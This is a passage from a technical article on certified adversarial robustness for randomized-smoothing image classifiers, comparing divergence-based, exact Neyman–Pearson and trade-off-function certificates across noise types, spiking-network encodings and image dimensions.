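| Uniform | total variation | 1 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.00059 | 0.00075 |

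Summing total variations under Gaussian noise reduces the certified radius by a factor of 49 between the two datasets, although the exact radius falls only by a factor of 7. The exact radius goes from about 70 times the certified radius to about 500 times, and this gap comes entirely from the proof method. Summing order-infinity divergences under Laplace noise also reduces the certified radius by a factor of 49, because each coordinate's divergence is t/λ for every shift t.

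With uniform noise, the proof loses little. The formula of Lee and colleagues gives an exact ℓ∞ radius of

2b(1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d)),

which for large d is close to 1.02b/d at p_A = 0.9. Adding total variations gives 0.8b/d. Both shrink as 1/d, so the steeper decline belongs to the noise. Kumar and colleagues calculate that uniform noise would need a standard deviation proportional to √d to keep an ℓ2 radius constant, and proportional to d for an ℓ∞ radius. Against an ℓ1 attacker, however, the exact radius is 0.8b, or 0.35 at this noise level, slightly more than the 0.32 for Gaussian noise. The best noise therefore depends on the norm.

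### When the attacker may change only some coordinates

An ℓ0 limit restricts how many coordinates an attacker can change but not by how much, so the natural model adds a fixed amount to the sum for each changed coordinate, the case q = 0. Gaussian noise works poorly against this attacker because moving one coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 1/(2σ²) to the KL sum. At σ = 0.25 this is 8, nearly 16 times the budget of 0.511. Certifying even one such change requires σ of about 1.

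Lee and colleagues instead use discrete noise, which is equivalent to keeping each coordinate's value with probability s and otherwise replacing it with one of the 256 grey levels at random. If an attacker changes a coordinate, its noisy distributions before and after the change differ only in which grey level gets the extra probability s. The total variation distance between them is therefore s, whether the change is one grey level or 200, and the sum over k changed coordinates is ks.

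Unchanged coordinates add nothing to the sum, so it does not depend on d. With s = 0.03 and a total-variation budget of 0.4, the sum certifies arbitrary changes to 13 coordinates in an image of any size. KL divergence is usually the better choice, but here it certifies only 7 because it gives great weight to the large probability ratio at the original value. The exact certificate of Lee and colleagues also depends only on the number of changed coordinates.

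The sum depends on dimension again when the attacker controls a fixed share of the image. A sticker that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 32 by 32 image covers 21 by 21 pixels when the same scene is 224 by 224. The number of changed coordinates rises from 27 to 1,323, so the sum rises 49-fold. To stay within the budget of 0.4, s must be below 0.0148 for the small image and below 0.0003 for the large one.

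In both cases, this leaves an average of at most about 45 coordinates, out of 3,072 or 150,528, that keep their values by design. A patch that covers a share φ of the image limits this average to 0.4/φ, so increasing the resolution does not raise the limit. The requirement is also stricter than necessary for a sticker, because an ℓ0 certificate covers changes scattered anywhere in the image as well as those in a single block.

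### One grey level on two datasets

Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by one grey level, 1/255, and the smoothed classifier uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the KL budget is 0.511. Each coordinate adds

(1/255)²/(2 × 0.25²) = 0.000123.

The sum is 0.378 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is within the budget. For an ImageNet image it is 18.5, more than 36 times the budget. The sum reaches the budget at about 4,150 coordinates, so the largest square colour image that stays within it is 37 by 37 pixels.

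| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| KL sum for a change of 1/255 everywhere | 0.378 | 18.5 |
| KL budget | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| ℓ2 length of that change | 0.217 | 1.52 |
| Certified ℓ2 radius, best Rényi order | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Certified ℓ∞ radius, best Rényi order | 1.19/255 | 0.17/255 |
| σ needed to certify 1/255 by KL | 0.215 | 1.51 |

The sum grows by a factor of 49, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks by a factor of √49 = 7. The ℓ2 radius stays at 0.258, while the perturbation's ℓ2 norm grows by a factor of 7.

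Better proofs recover little of this loss. The exact certificate raises the ImageNet radius from 0.17 to 0.21 grey levels, or 24%, and the exact CIFAR-10 radius is still seven times larger. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture the same label, the exact ℓ∞ radius would be only 0.63 grey levels. Lin and colleagues, who report ℓ∞ results for both datasets in grey levels, describe the radii as inherently small.

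To certify a change of 1/255 with the same votes, the KL method needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 times the full black-to-white range on ImageNet, but less than a quarter of that range on CIFAR-10.

These figures hold σ and the top-class probability fixed while d changes. With two labels, the best-order radius is σ·k/√d, where k depends only on the votes. The factor of 7 therefore compares two images on which the base classifier votes equally clearly at the same noise level. If the larger image could tolerate seven times the noise with no change in the votes, its ℓ∞ radius would match that of the smaller one. Whether real images allow this must be tested empirically, since it cannot be derived from the sum of divergences.

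## When the bound depends on the pixel's value

Gaussian noise has the same spread at every pixel, so the KL sum depends on how far each coordinate moves, not on where it starts. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the exact Gaussian bounds share this property. Some systems instead randomize their input with noise that is larger for some pixel values than for others, and zero for a few. Summing per-coordinate divergences is the natural method for such inputs, but each term then depends on the image.

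### Replacing pixels with coin flips

The main example comes from spiking neural networks, whose units exchange binary pulses (spikes) over T time steps, a design that saves energy on specialized chips. Poisson encoding turns an image into spikes by flipping a coin for each coordinate at each step. A coordinate with value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a spike with probability x. (Despite the name, each flip has a Bernoulli distribution.)

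If an attacker raises x to x + δ, the KL divergence of one altered flip from the original is

(x + δ) ln((x + δ)/x) + (1 − x − δ) ln((1 − x − δ)/(1 − x)).

For small δ the first term is about δ + δ²/(2x) and the second about −δ + δ²/(2(1 − x)). The linear parts cancel, and T independent flips give

T·δ²/(2x(1 − x)).

This is the divergence that Gaussian noise of variance x(1 − x)/T would give. At mid-grey, x = ½, it equals 2Tδ². With T = 8 and a change of one grey level, 1/255, each coordinate adds 0.000246. The sum is 0.76 for a CIFAR-10 image and 37 for an ImageNet image, against a budget of 0.511 for votes of 0.9 and 0.1. Reducing T to 5 would bring the CIFAR-10 sum within the budget. The ImageNet sum would still be nine times the budget at T = 1, with a single flip per coordinate.

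The KL divergence is smallest for mid-grey pixels, where x(1 − x) is largest, so real images have a larger KL sum than a uniformly mid-grey image. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) report in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* that the sum of 2x(1 − x) over an image averages 994 for CIFAR-10 and 54,701 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 1/(2x(1 − x)) is at least d² divided by that sum. The average KL sum is therefore at least 1.17 for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet-100.

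The factor T is consistent with older experiments. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) found that Poisson encoding raises accuracy under attack, and that the gain is larger with fewer time steps.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) went further in *RSC-SNN*, describing Poisson encoding and Gaussian smoothing as equivalent. They proved only that both methods produce a noisy input with mean x, and that the variance per coordinate is x(1 − x) under Poisson encoding and σ² under Gaussian noise. Their other evidence is a high cosine similarity between images encoded in the two ways. Equal means do not bound any divergence, and Poisson encoding adds no noise at x = 0.

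Wu and colleagues measure accuracy under attack and report no certified radius. On ImageNet, they attacked a spiking network with PGD, an iterative gradient attack that could change every coordinate by up to 8/255. The network's accuracy was 0.0% with unrandomized input, 4.7% with Poisson encoding and 7.4% with their proposed encoding, which draws Gaussian noise once and repeats the noisy image at every time step. A variant that drew fresh noise at each time step was less robust. This is consistent with the summed divergence, because T independent draws multiply the KL divergence by T.

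### Black and white pixels

The quadratic formula fails for coordinates at 0 or 1. A coordinate at 0 never produces a spike. If the attacker raises it to 1/255, the probability of a spike within eight steps is about 3%. A spike was impossible under the original input, so the KL divergence of the altered input from the original is infinite, as it is for uniform noise. The Rényi divergence is also infinite at every order above 1, the range in which Li and colleagues derive their budget. One such coordinate makes the whole sum infinite, even in a small image. The same happens when the attacker lowers a coordinate from 1.

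Exchanging the two distributions gives the KL divergence of the original from the altered input, which is finite for a black coordinate, about Tδ. A certificate can use it with a budget of 0.368. But this divergence is infinite for a coordinate at grey level 1 that the attacker lowers to 0, so neither order gives a usable bound for an image that contains both values.

Total variation and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 stay finite. The table gives their values for a change of one grey level with T = 8 and the number of altered coordinates that fit within each budget.

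| Quantity added | Budget | One mid-grey coordinate | Number that fit | One black coordinate | Number that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.511 | 0.000246 | about 2,080 | infinite | 0 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.223 | 0.000123 | about 1,810 | 0.0314 | 7 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.0086 | 46 | 0.0309 | 12 |

Both finite measures grow linearly with the shift at a black coordinate, so the growth law applies there with q = 1.

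The infinite value for a single black coordinate is a fault of the proof. The worst possible classifier would switch to the rival label whenever it saw a spike that the original image could not produce, which lowers the winner's probability from 0.9 to 0.9 × (254/255)⁸ = 0.87. By this calculation, the label stays the same after changes to as many as 18 black coordinates. Beyond 18, the encoding is at fault. With 100 changed black coordinates, at least one such spike appears 96% of the time, so the altered image is easy to tell from the original and no proof that covers every classifier can succeed.

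A mixed calculation can still certify an image with a few black or white coordinates. It first changes only those coordinates, adds up their total variations, subtracts the sum from the winner's probability and adds it to the runner-up's. It then calculates a new KL budget from these weaker votes and compares it with the KL sum of the other coordinates. Five black coordinates turn votes of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.745 and 0.255, and the budget falls from 0.511 to 0.138. Coordinates close to black have finite KL divergences but still use much more of the budget than mid-grey ones. Raising a coordinate at grey level 1 by one level gives a divergence of 0.012, about 50 times that of a mid-grey one.

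### A published certificate for Poisson encoding

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) also uses total variation, and gives the first certificate for spiking networks with Poisson encoding. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already certified spiking networks by tracking the range of each unit's possible values. The total variation between two single flips is |δ|, whatever the value of x. Adding over coordinates shows that no label's probability can change by more than the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. With T = 1, the label is therefore safe within an ℓ1 radius of p_A − ½, even for black pixels.

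For several time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove a radius of

(p_A − ½)/(T·3^(T−1)).

At T = 4 the denominator is 108. They certified 37% of CIFAR-10 test images and 25% of ImageNet-100 images at a radius of 0.45/108, which allows one coordinate to change by one grey level. They describe the radii as "not entirely vacuous" and suggest that a tighter bound might improve them.

A tighter bound follows from their result for one flip. Encoding an image with T flips per coordinate is the same as encoding T copies with one flip each, and a perturbation's total ℓ1 norm across the copies is T times its norm on the single image. The denominator can therefore be T instead of T·3^(T−1), which at T = 4 makes every radius 27 times larger with the same networks and votes. No smaller denominator works in general, because the output probability of a classifier that reacts to any spike from a black coordinate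 changes at a rate of T as the coordinate rises from 0.

The radius does not depend on d, as the growth law predicts for an ℓ1 attacker. It gives almost no guarantee against an ℓ∞ attacker, because changing every coordinate by one grey level has an ℓ1 norm of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 590 on ImageNet, while the radius never exceeds ½.

### The worst value or the actual image

The simplest way to avoid infinite divergences is to keep the spike probabilities away from 0 and 1, for example by mapping black to 0.1 and white to 0.9. *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (2022) does this to protect users' data when many devices train a model together. It keeps every coin's probability between ½ − θ and ½ + θ, and proves that the Rényi divergence is largest when the probabilities are at those limits.

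A privacy guarantee must hold for all possible data, so it has to assume extreme values, but a robustness certificate concerns one known image and can use that image's actual values. The table compares the two approaches for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, again with T = 8 and a change of one grey level. The middle row combines the quadratic formula with the average pixel statistics above, which limit the mean sum to a narrow range.

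| Values used in the KL sum | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ImageNet-100 in the middle row) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey everywhere (best case) | 0.48 | 23.7 |
| Actual images, on average | 0.62 to 0.79 | 28.7 to 35.2 |
| Black or white everywhere (worst case) | 1.34 | 65.9 |

Using the image's actual pixel values instead of the worst case roughly halves the bound. This can decide whether a CIFAR-10 image passes, since a mostly grey one would fall within the budget of 0.511 but exceed it under the worst-case bound. On ImageNet, the outcome is the same either way.

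An even narrower range of spike probabilities would lower the sum, but it would also reduce the contrast of the network's input. To lower the ImageNet sum to 0.511 at T = 8, black pixels would have to spike 44% of the time and white pixels 56%.

### Rounding at random between levels

In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise of Poisson encoding to recover accuracy. They divide the scale into N equal intervals and, at each time step, round the pixel value x at random to one of the two nearest levels. The probability of rounding up is f, the fractional part of xN, so the average result is x. The variance is f(1 − f)/N², which is at most 1/(4N²). With N = 1 the method is Poisson encoding, and as N grows its output approaches the plain image.

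They tested it on CIFAR-10 with N = 2 and CIFAR-100 with N = 3, both with T = 8 and attacks of up to 8/255 per coordinate. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are for a network with ordinary training.

| Encoding | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | APGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random rounding, N = 2 | 87.4% | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Poisson | 81.7% | 14.7% | 29.1% |

Combining random rounding with existing defences gave better results, averaging up to 34% across the attacks. On CIFAR-100, the best average was 18%.

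These figures measure accuracy under particular attacks. They are not certified bounds, and they may overstate the robustness. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, was the stronger attack against an adversarially trained network that received plain images. But with random rounding, APGD left the ordinary network with 16.8% accuracy, while ten steps of PGD reduced it to 9.4%. The randomness may have made adversarial images harder for the attack to find without removing them.

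Liu and colleagues give no certificate, but the same sum applies. While a coordinate stays between the same two levels, a shift of δ changes f by Nδ, and the KL divergence is about

T·N²δ²/(2f(1 − f)).

Its smallest value, halfway between levels, is N² times that of Poisson encoding at mid-grey. With N = 2 and a change of one grey level, the sum is at least 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 148 for ImageNet. With the 8/255 change used in the attacks, the sum is at least about 190 for CIFAR-10.

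Crossing a rounding level is worse because it makes the KL divergence infinite. With N = 2, the levels are 0, ½ and 1. A coordinate at grey level 127 rounds to 0 or ½, and one at 128 rounds to ½ or 1. Moving from 127 to 128 makes 0 impossible and 1 possible, so the divergence is infinite in both orders. Random rounding therefore has an infinite divergence at mid-grey, where the divergence under Poisson encoding is smallest. The signed encoding that Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu propose, which subtracts the average colour and sends positive or negative spikes, has the same problem at the average colour.

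If grey levels were evenly distributed, a CIFAR-10 image would have 48 coordinates where a one-level change could make the divergence infinite, and an ImageNet image would have 2,352.

Total variation again stays finite, at most N|δ| per time step, even when the shift crosses a level. This gives an ℓ1 radius of (p_A − ½)/(TN). With N = 2, T = 8 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.025, or about six grey levels summed over the whole image.

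Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, avoid the problem by randomizing the levels. They cut the scale at random points spaced 2λ apart and replace each value with the centre of its interval. A shift of δ changes the result only if a cut falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δ|/2λ for small shifts. Adding these probabilities over the coordinates gives a valid bound even if the cuts for different coordinates are not independent.

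A single Poisson flip is closely related, because it amounts to comparing x with a hidden random threshold. At λ = ½, Levine and Feizi's method gives the classifier both the threshold and the result of the comparison, with the same guarantee. Larger values of λ give larger radii. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, Levine and Feizi certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images, versus 17% for additive uniform noise under the same training. Their bound is still linear in each shift, so its ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/d.

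### Adding noise before rounding

Adding noise before discretizing keeps the KL divergence finite, because every possible output colour then has some chance of being chosen. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add Gaussian noise to each pixel and then replace the noisy pixel with the nearest of a few representative colours. They calculate each pixel's KL divergence using the actual image, sum the results, and add a small term because they choose the colours from the image itself.

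With Gaussian noise, pixels close to a representative colour contribute little divergence, whereas under random rounding, pixels close to a level contribute the most. The difference comes from how s(x), the probability of the rarer outcome, changes with x. The KL divergence per draw is about δ²s′(x)²/(2s(1 − s)). Under random rounding, the slope s′ stays at N as s falls to zero, so this ratio grows without limit. With Gaussian noise, the slope falls along with s, fast enough for the ratio to shrink.

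On ImageNet, with a noise standard deviation of 32 grey levels and five colours, rounding reduced the KL bound to about a third of the Gaussian one, but the certificates were still useful only for changes below a tenth of a grey level. Zhang and Liang attribute this to adding the bounds of individual pixels, which makes the total loose at ImageNet's resolution. Part of the looseness comes from their use of Pinsker's inequality to derive the budget. For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, their budget is 0.32 instead of 0.511. Correcting that would enlarge the radius by about a quarter. Cutting the divergence to a third enlarges the radius by a factor of 1.7, while the increase in dimension from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet divides it by 7.

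## Tighter ways to combine the coordinates

Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate, and the winning label gets 0.9 of the votes and the other label 0.1. Each rule for combining the coordinates gives a lower bound on the winning label's probability after the shift. If that bound is above one half, the attack cannot change the label.

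| Rule | Gaussian total | Gaussian floor | Laplace total | Laplace floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add total variations | 19.2 | 0 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Add pure privacy bounds | infinite | 0 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| Add KL divergences | 0.378 | 0.56 | 0.750 | 0.40 |
| Add Rényi divergences, best order | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Total variation of the whole image | 0.336 | 0.56 | 0.460 | 0.44 |
| Exact test on the whole image | – | 0.66 | – | 0.52 |

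Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the sum of 19.2 is useless as a bound. The true value for the whole image is 0.336. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* lists a multiplicative rule, 1 − (1 − TV₁)(1 − TV₂)…(1 − TV_d), which always stays below 1. Here it gives 0.999999996, which is no more useful. Neither rule accounts for how evidence from different coordinates mostly cancels. Some noisy values look more like the original image and others more like the altered one, and only the net evidence helps an observer tell the two images apart.

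The loss is more serious in the Laplace columns, where the label is safe but both tests fail to certify it. The KL sum of 0.750 exceeds its budget of 0.511, and even the true total variation of the whole image, 0.460, exceeds its budget of 0.4.

### Advanced composition

Privacy research has an improved rule for pure bounds, known as advanced composition. It starts from the log-likelihood ratio of the whole noisy image z,

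ln(q(z)/p(z)) = ln(q₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁)) + … + ln(q_d(z_d)/p_d(z_d)),

where p is the density of noisy copies of the original and q that of the altered image. Under Laplace noise of scale λ, a shift of t keeps each term between −t/λ and t/λ. In the example t/λ is 0.0222.

Adding pure bounds assumes that all 3,072 terms reach their maximum together. Because the terms are independent, this almost never happens. Their sum averages 0.750 under q, which is the KL divergence, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it strays. With probability at least 1 − τ, the sum is at most

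KL + (t/λ)√(2d ln(1/τ)).

For τ = 0.05, this gives κ = 3.76, compared with 68.1 for the simple sum. The result is a PixelDP-style privacy condition that holds except with probability 0.05.

The rule also corrects the growth with dimension, since its main term is proportional to √d, while the simple sum is proportional to d. With the best τ for two labels, advanced composition certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.46 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.066 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 radius is therefore 7 times the ImageNet radius, compared with 49 times when pure bounds are added. Adding KL divergences still certifies larger radii, 0.82 and 0.118, because Hoeffding's inequality and the privacy condition are both loose.

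### The exact certificate for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues avoid all these intermediate bounds. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to find the base classifier that the perturbation would degrade most among all those that produce the observed votes.

Let R be the region of noisy images to which the base classifier assigns a rival label, so P(R) = p_B. Let S be the region where q(z)/p(z) is at least a threshold t, chosen so that P(S) = p_B. By the lemma, Q(R) ≤ Q(S), so no rival region with probability p_B before the perturbation has a higher probability after it than S.

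The proof sets aside the part that R and S share. What remains of each region has the same probability under P. In the rest of R the ratio is below t, and in the rest of S it is at least t. Therefore

Q(R outside S) ≤ t·P(R outside S) = t·P(S outside R) ≤ Q(S outside R).

Adding the shared part back to both sides gives Q(R) ≤ Q(S). Reversing the inequalities in the same argument gives the worst region for the winning label.

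For Gaussian noise and a perturbation δ of the original image x, the log-likelihood ratio is

ln(q(z)/p(z)) = δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ².

The noisy image matters only through δ·(z − x), its position along the direction of the perturbation. In directions perpendicular to δ, the noise has the same distribution before and after the perturbation, so it doesn't help distinguish the original image from the perturbed one. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

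This reduces the problem from 3,072 dimensions to one. Let μ = ‖δ‖/σ be the length of the perturbation in standard deviations of the noise. The perturbation moves a bell curve by μ standard deviations, so the winner's probability falls at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ),

and the runner-up's rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ). The winner keeps its lead as long as the first value exceeds the second, which gives the radius

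r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two labels, this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), or 1.28σ at p_A = 0.9. In the CIFAR-10 example, μ is 0.87, so the top label's probability stays at least Φ(1.28 − 0.87) = 0.66.

The formula for the radius does not contain d, and the radius is the largest that can be certified from the votes alone. For any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same votes whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation. They assign the winner and the runner-up to the two worst regions, which do not overlap when p_A + p_B is at most 1. The set of perturbations that can be certified from the votes with Gaussian noise is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball.

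| Certificate | ℓ2 radius at p_A = 0.9 | Share of the exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.39σ | 30% |
| KL | 1.01σ | 79% |
| Rényi, best order | 1.03σ | 81% |
| Total variation of the whole image | 1.05σ | 82% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 1.28σ | 100% |

Each of these radii is σ multiplied by a function of the votes, so the ratio between them does not depend on d. The ratio also varies little with the votes. The exact radius is 25% larger than the Rényi radius when the vote is nearly tied, and 18% larger when all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label.

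"Exact" here refers to what can be proved from the votes, which may be less than the classifier's true robustness. Cohen and colleagues show that if the base classifier is linear with two labels, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. They also describe a one-dimensional classifier that outputs one label in a central strip and the other everywhere else. Its smoothed version gives the same label at every point, yet the certificate at the centre of the strip can be arbitrarily small.

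A divergence-based certificate can also give a larger radius than a Neyman–Pearson certificate when the system departs from the standard setting. For the filtered systems that Khilji and colleagues study, a valid Neyman–Pearson certificate has to use the probability that a noisy copy both passes the filter and receives the label. In the example where their KL certificate gives a radius of 0.095, the Neyman–Pearson certificate gives only 0.041.

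### Trade-off functions

For other noise, the worst region is still the one with the largest likelihood ratios, but its probability seldom has a simple formula. Dong, Roth and Su's f-differential privacy organizes the calculation by describing a pair of distributions with a curve, the trade-off function F. An observer sees one noisy image and raises an alarm if it seems to come from the altered original. F(a) is the lowest possible rate of missed alterations when the false alarm rate is a.

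*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) turns this curve into a certificate by counting every output other than the winning label as an alarm. On the original image, the false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. On the altered image, a miss means that the winning label appears, so its probability is at least F(1 − p_A). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − F(p_B). The alteration cannot change the predicted label if F(1 − p_A) is greater than 1 − F(p_B).

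For two Gaussians μ standard deviations apart, the curve is

G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ),

and substituting it gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues. The rule for combining independent Gaussian coordinates is

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_d²).

Each coordinate in the example has μ_i = 0.0157, so the whole image has μ = 0.0157 × √3,072 = 0.87. The corresponding total variations are close to 0.4μ_i, and adding them amounts to adding the μ_i without squaring. That is why their sum grows √d times too fast. (Lyu and colleagues use the squared rule for systems that add noise in several steps, each depending on the last.)

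Unlike KL divergence or total variation, a trade-off function keeps all the information a certificate needs. Lyu and colleagues note that it is enough to calculate any divergence between the two distributions. But combining two general trade-off functions takes much more work than adding two numbers.

### The central limit theorem

With thousands of coordinates, an approximation can replace most of that work. The log-likelihood ratio of the whole image is a sum of many small independent terms, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. Dong, Roth and Su prove a central limit theorem for trade-off functions: as the number of small, similar contributions grows, the combined curve approaches G_μ for some μ. For smooth noise and a small shift t in every coordinate,

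μ ≈ t√(dI),

where I is the Fisher information of the noise in one coordinate.

Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has I = 2/0.25² = 32, so shifting each of 3,072 coordinates by 1/255 gives μ ≈ 1.23. This is below the threshold for p_A = 0.9, which is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the image passes. The KL test requires μ²/2 to be below 0.511, or μ below 1.01, so the image fails that test.

The approximation alone is not a proof. The theorem's Berry–Esseen-type error bound is about 0.56/√d here, or 0.010. This error can affect both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and allowing for both lowers the floor from 0.52 to 0.49, just under the required 0.5. On an ImageNet image, the error bound shrinks to 0.0014, but μ for the same one-level change is 8.6, so the certificate fails by a wide margin.

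By the same formula, combining the coordinates more tightly helps by only a constant factor for other smooth noises too. In high dimension, the KL test and the exact test both reduce to a limit on t√(dI). When p_A = 0.9, the limit is 1.01 for the KL test and 1.28 for the exact test, regardless of d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most about 1.28/√(dI).

With random spikes, the exact calculation is easy for a uniform image. Suppose a spiking network encodes a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with eight coin flips per coordinate. If the attacker raises every coordinate by one grey level, the KL sum is 0.76, which exceeds the budget. But all 24,576 flips have the same probability, so the total number of spikes contains all the evidence about which image was encoded. The total averages 12,288 for the original image and 12,384 for the altered one, with a standard deviation of 78. The gap is again 1.23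 standard deviations, so the exact test certifies the label. Most real images are harder to certify. At a KL sum of 1.17, the lower bound on the CIFAR-10 average, μ would be about 1.53, which is too large for the exact test as well.

The theorem does not cover uniform noise. Its likelihood ratio is 1 where the two distributions overlap and zero or infinite elsewhere, so the logarithms do not form a bell curve. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* shows that the total variation of the whole image determines every other divergence in this case, and that the multiplicative rule for total variation is exact. For a one-level change to all of a CIFAR-10 image, the total variation is 0.999999, so the two distributions barely overlap and no method of combining the coordinates can certify the label.

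### Numerical convolution

Where the approximation is too close to call, a computer can calculate the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio directly. Adding independent random quantities corresponds to convolving their distributions. For one coordinate under Laplace noise, on a noisy copy of the original image, the log-likelihood ratio equals

- −t/λ with probability ½,
- t/λ with probability ½·exp(−t/λ), and
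- a value in between the rest of the time.

In the example these probabilities are 0.500, 0.489 and 0.011. The computer places this distribution on a fine grid and convolves it with itself to get the distribution for two coordinates, then convolves that result with itself for four, and so on. By saving some intermediate results, it needs only 12 convolutions for 3,072 coordinates and 20 for 150,528. Under the distribution of the altered image, rounding the log-likelihood ratio up to the next grid point overstates the evidence, so the certificate stays valid.

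In the example, the exact floor is 0.52. The central limit approximation was accurate to about two decimal places, and its theoretical error bound was far larger than the actual error.

A certificate must cover every permitted perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit, checking one is enough, because *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* proves that shifting every coordinate by the full limit is the worst case for every divergence. Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst case puts the whole perturbation in one coordinate.

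An ℓ2 limit of L is harder to handle for Laplace noise because different perturbations are worst for different divergences. The paper covers them all with a single perturbation that is worse than any permitted one. It shifts √d coordinates by L each, rounded up to 56 coordinates for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. At p_A = 0.9, this method certifies a radius of about 0.18λ on CIFAR-10 and 0.07λ on ImageNet. The decline comes from the proof, since adding KL divergences certifies at least 1.01λ on both. Each coordinate contributes at most δ_i²/2λ², so the sum cannot exceed L²/2λ². The KL calculation is rougher but certifies a much larger radius because it keeps to the ℓ2 limit, while the paper's exact calculation uses a perturbation that exceeds it.

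### Using many divergences at once

Trade-off functions have a counterpart in the language of divergences. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers using f-Divergences*, start from the general form

D_w(Q‖P) = ∫ p(z)·w(q(z)/p(z)) dz,

where w is any convex function with w(1) = 0. Choosing w(u) = u ln u gives KL divergence, and ½|u − 1| gives total variation. (Despite the similar names, f-divergences and f-differential privacy are different ideas.)

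Their certificate takes upper bounds on one or more of these divergences. It then finds the smallest lead the winner can have over the runner-up under those bounds, with the total probability divided among the winner, the runner-up and all other labels. If that lead is positive, the label is safe. Finding the lead is a convex optimization problem with three unknowns, whatever the size of the image. With a single Rényi divergence, the certificate reduces to the budget of Li and colleagues.

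Most choices of divergence give a certificate that is too weak. The exception is the family of hockey-stick divergences, one for each positive number β. For β of at least 1,

H_β(Q‖P) = the largest value of Q(S) − β·P(S) over all regions S.

At β = 1 this is total variation. At β = e^κ it is the smallest τ for which the corresponding half of the PixelDP condition holds.

The definition immediately limits how much a rival can gain. If a rival has probability p_B on the original image, its probability on the altered one is at most

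β·p_B + H_β.

Every β gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest ceiling is the exact answer. The worst region S from the Neyman–Pearson proof, where q/p is at least a threshold t, also maximizes Q(S) − t·P(S). Setting β = t therefore turns the inequality into an equality, and the ceiling equals Q(S).

The table gives the rival's ceiling in the Gaussian example, where p_B = 0.1 and μ = 0.87.

| β | H_β | Ceiling on the rival's probability |
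|---|---|---|
| 1 (total variation) | 0.336 | 0.436 |
| 2.09 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.369 |

The lowest ceiling, 0.340, matches the exact floor of 0.66 for the winner, since the two sum to 1. In the Laplace example, total variation gives a ceiling of 0.56 and fails to certify the prediction, while β = 2.27 gives 0.48 and certifies it. In general, two values of β are enough, one for the winner and one for the runner-up, but finding them requires knowing H_β for all β.

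Every f-divergence is a weighted total of hockey-stick divergences, and for KL divergence the weight at β is 1/β. A certificate that uses KL divergence therefore reduces the whole curve of hockey-stick divergences to one number. Many different curves have the same KL divergence, so the certificate must hold for the least favourable of them.

Hockey-stick divergences give an exact result, but they do not add across coordinates. When an input has two independent parts, H_β for the whole is an average of the second part's hockey-stick divergence, evaluated at β divided by the first part's likelihood ratio. This rule requires the definition above to apply at every β, including those below 1. Adding a coordinate therefore requires the full curve of H_β against β for the others, and the computation is equivalent to convolution.

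### An application to poisoned training data

The framework helps most when the randomness has several sources. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* applies it to attackers who alter some of the training images and then place a trigger in the test image. The defence trains thousands of networks, each on a small random sample of the training set with added noise, and takes a vote.

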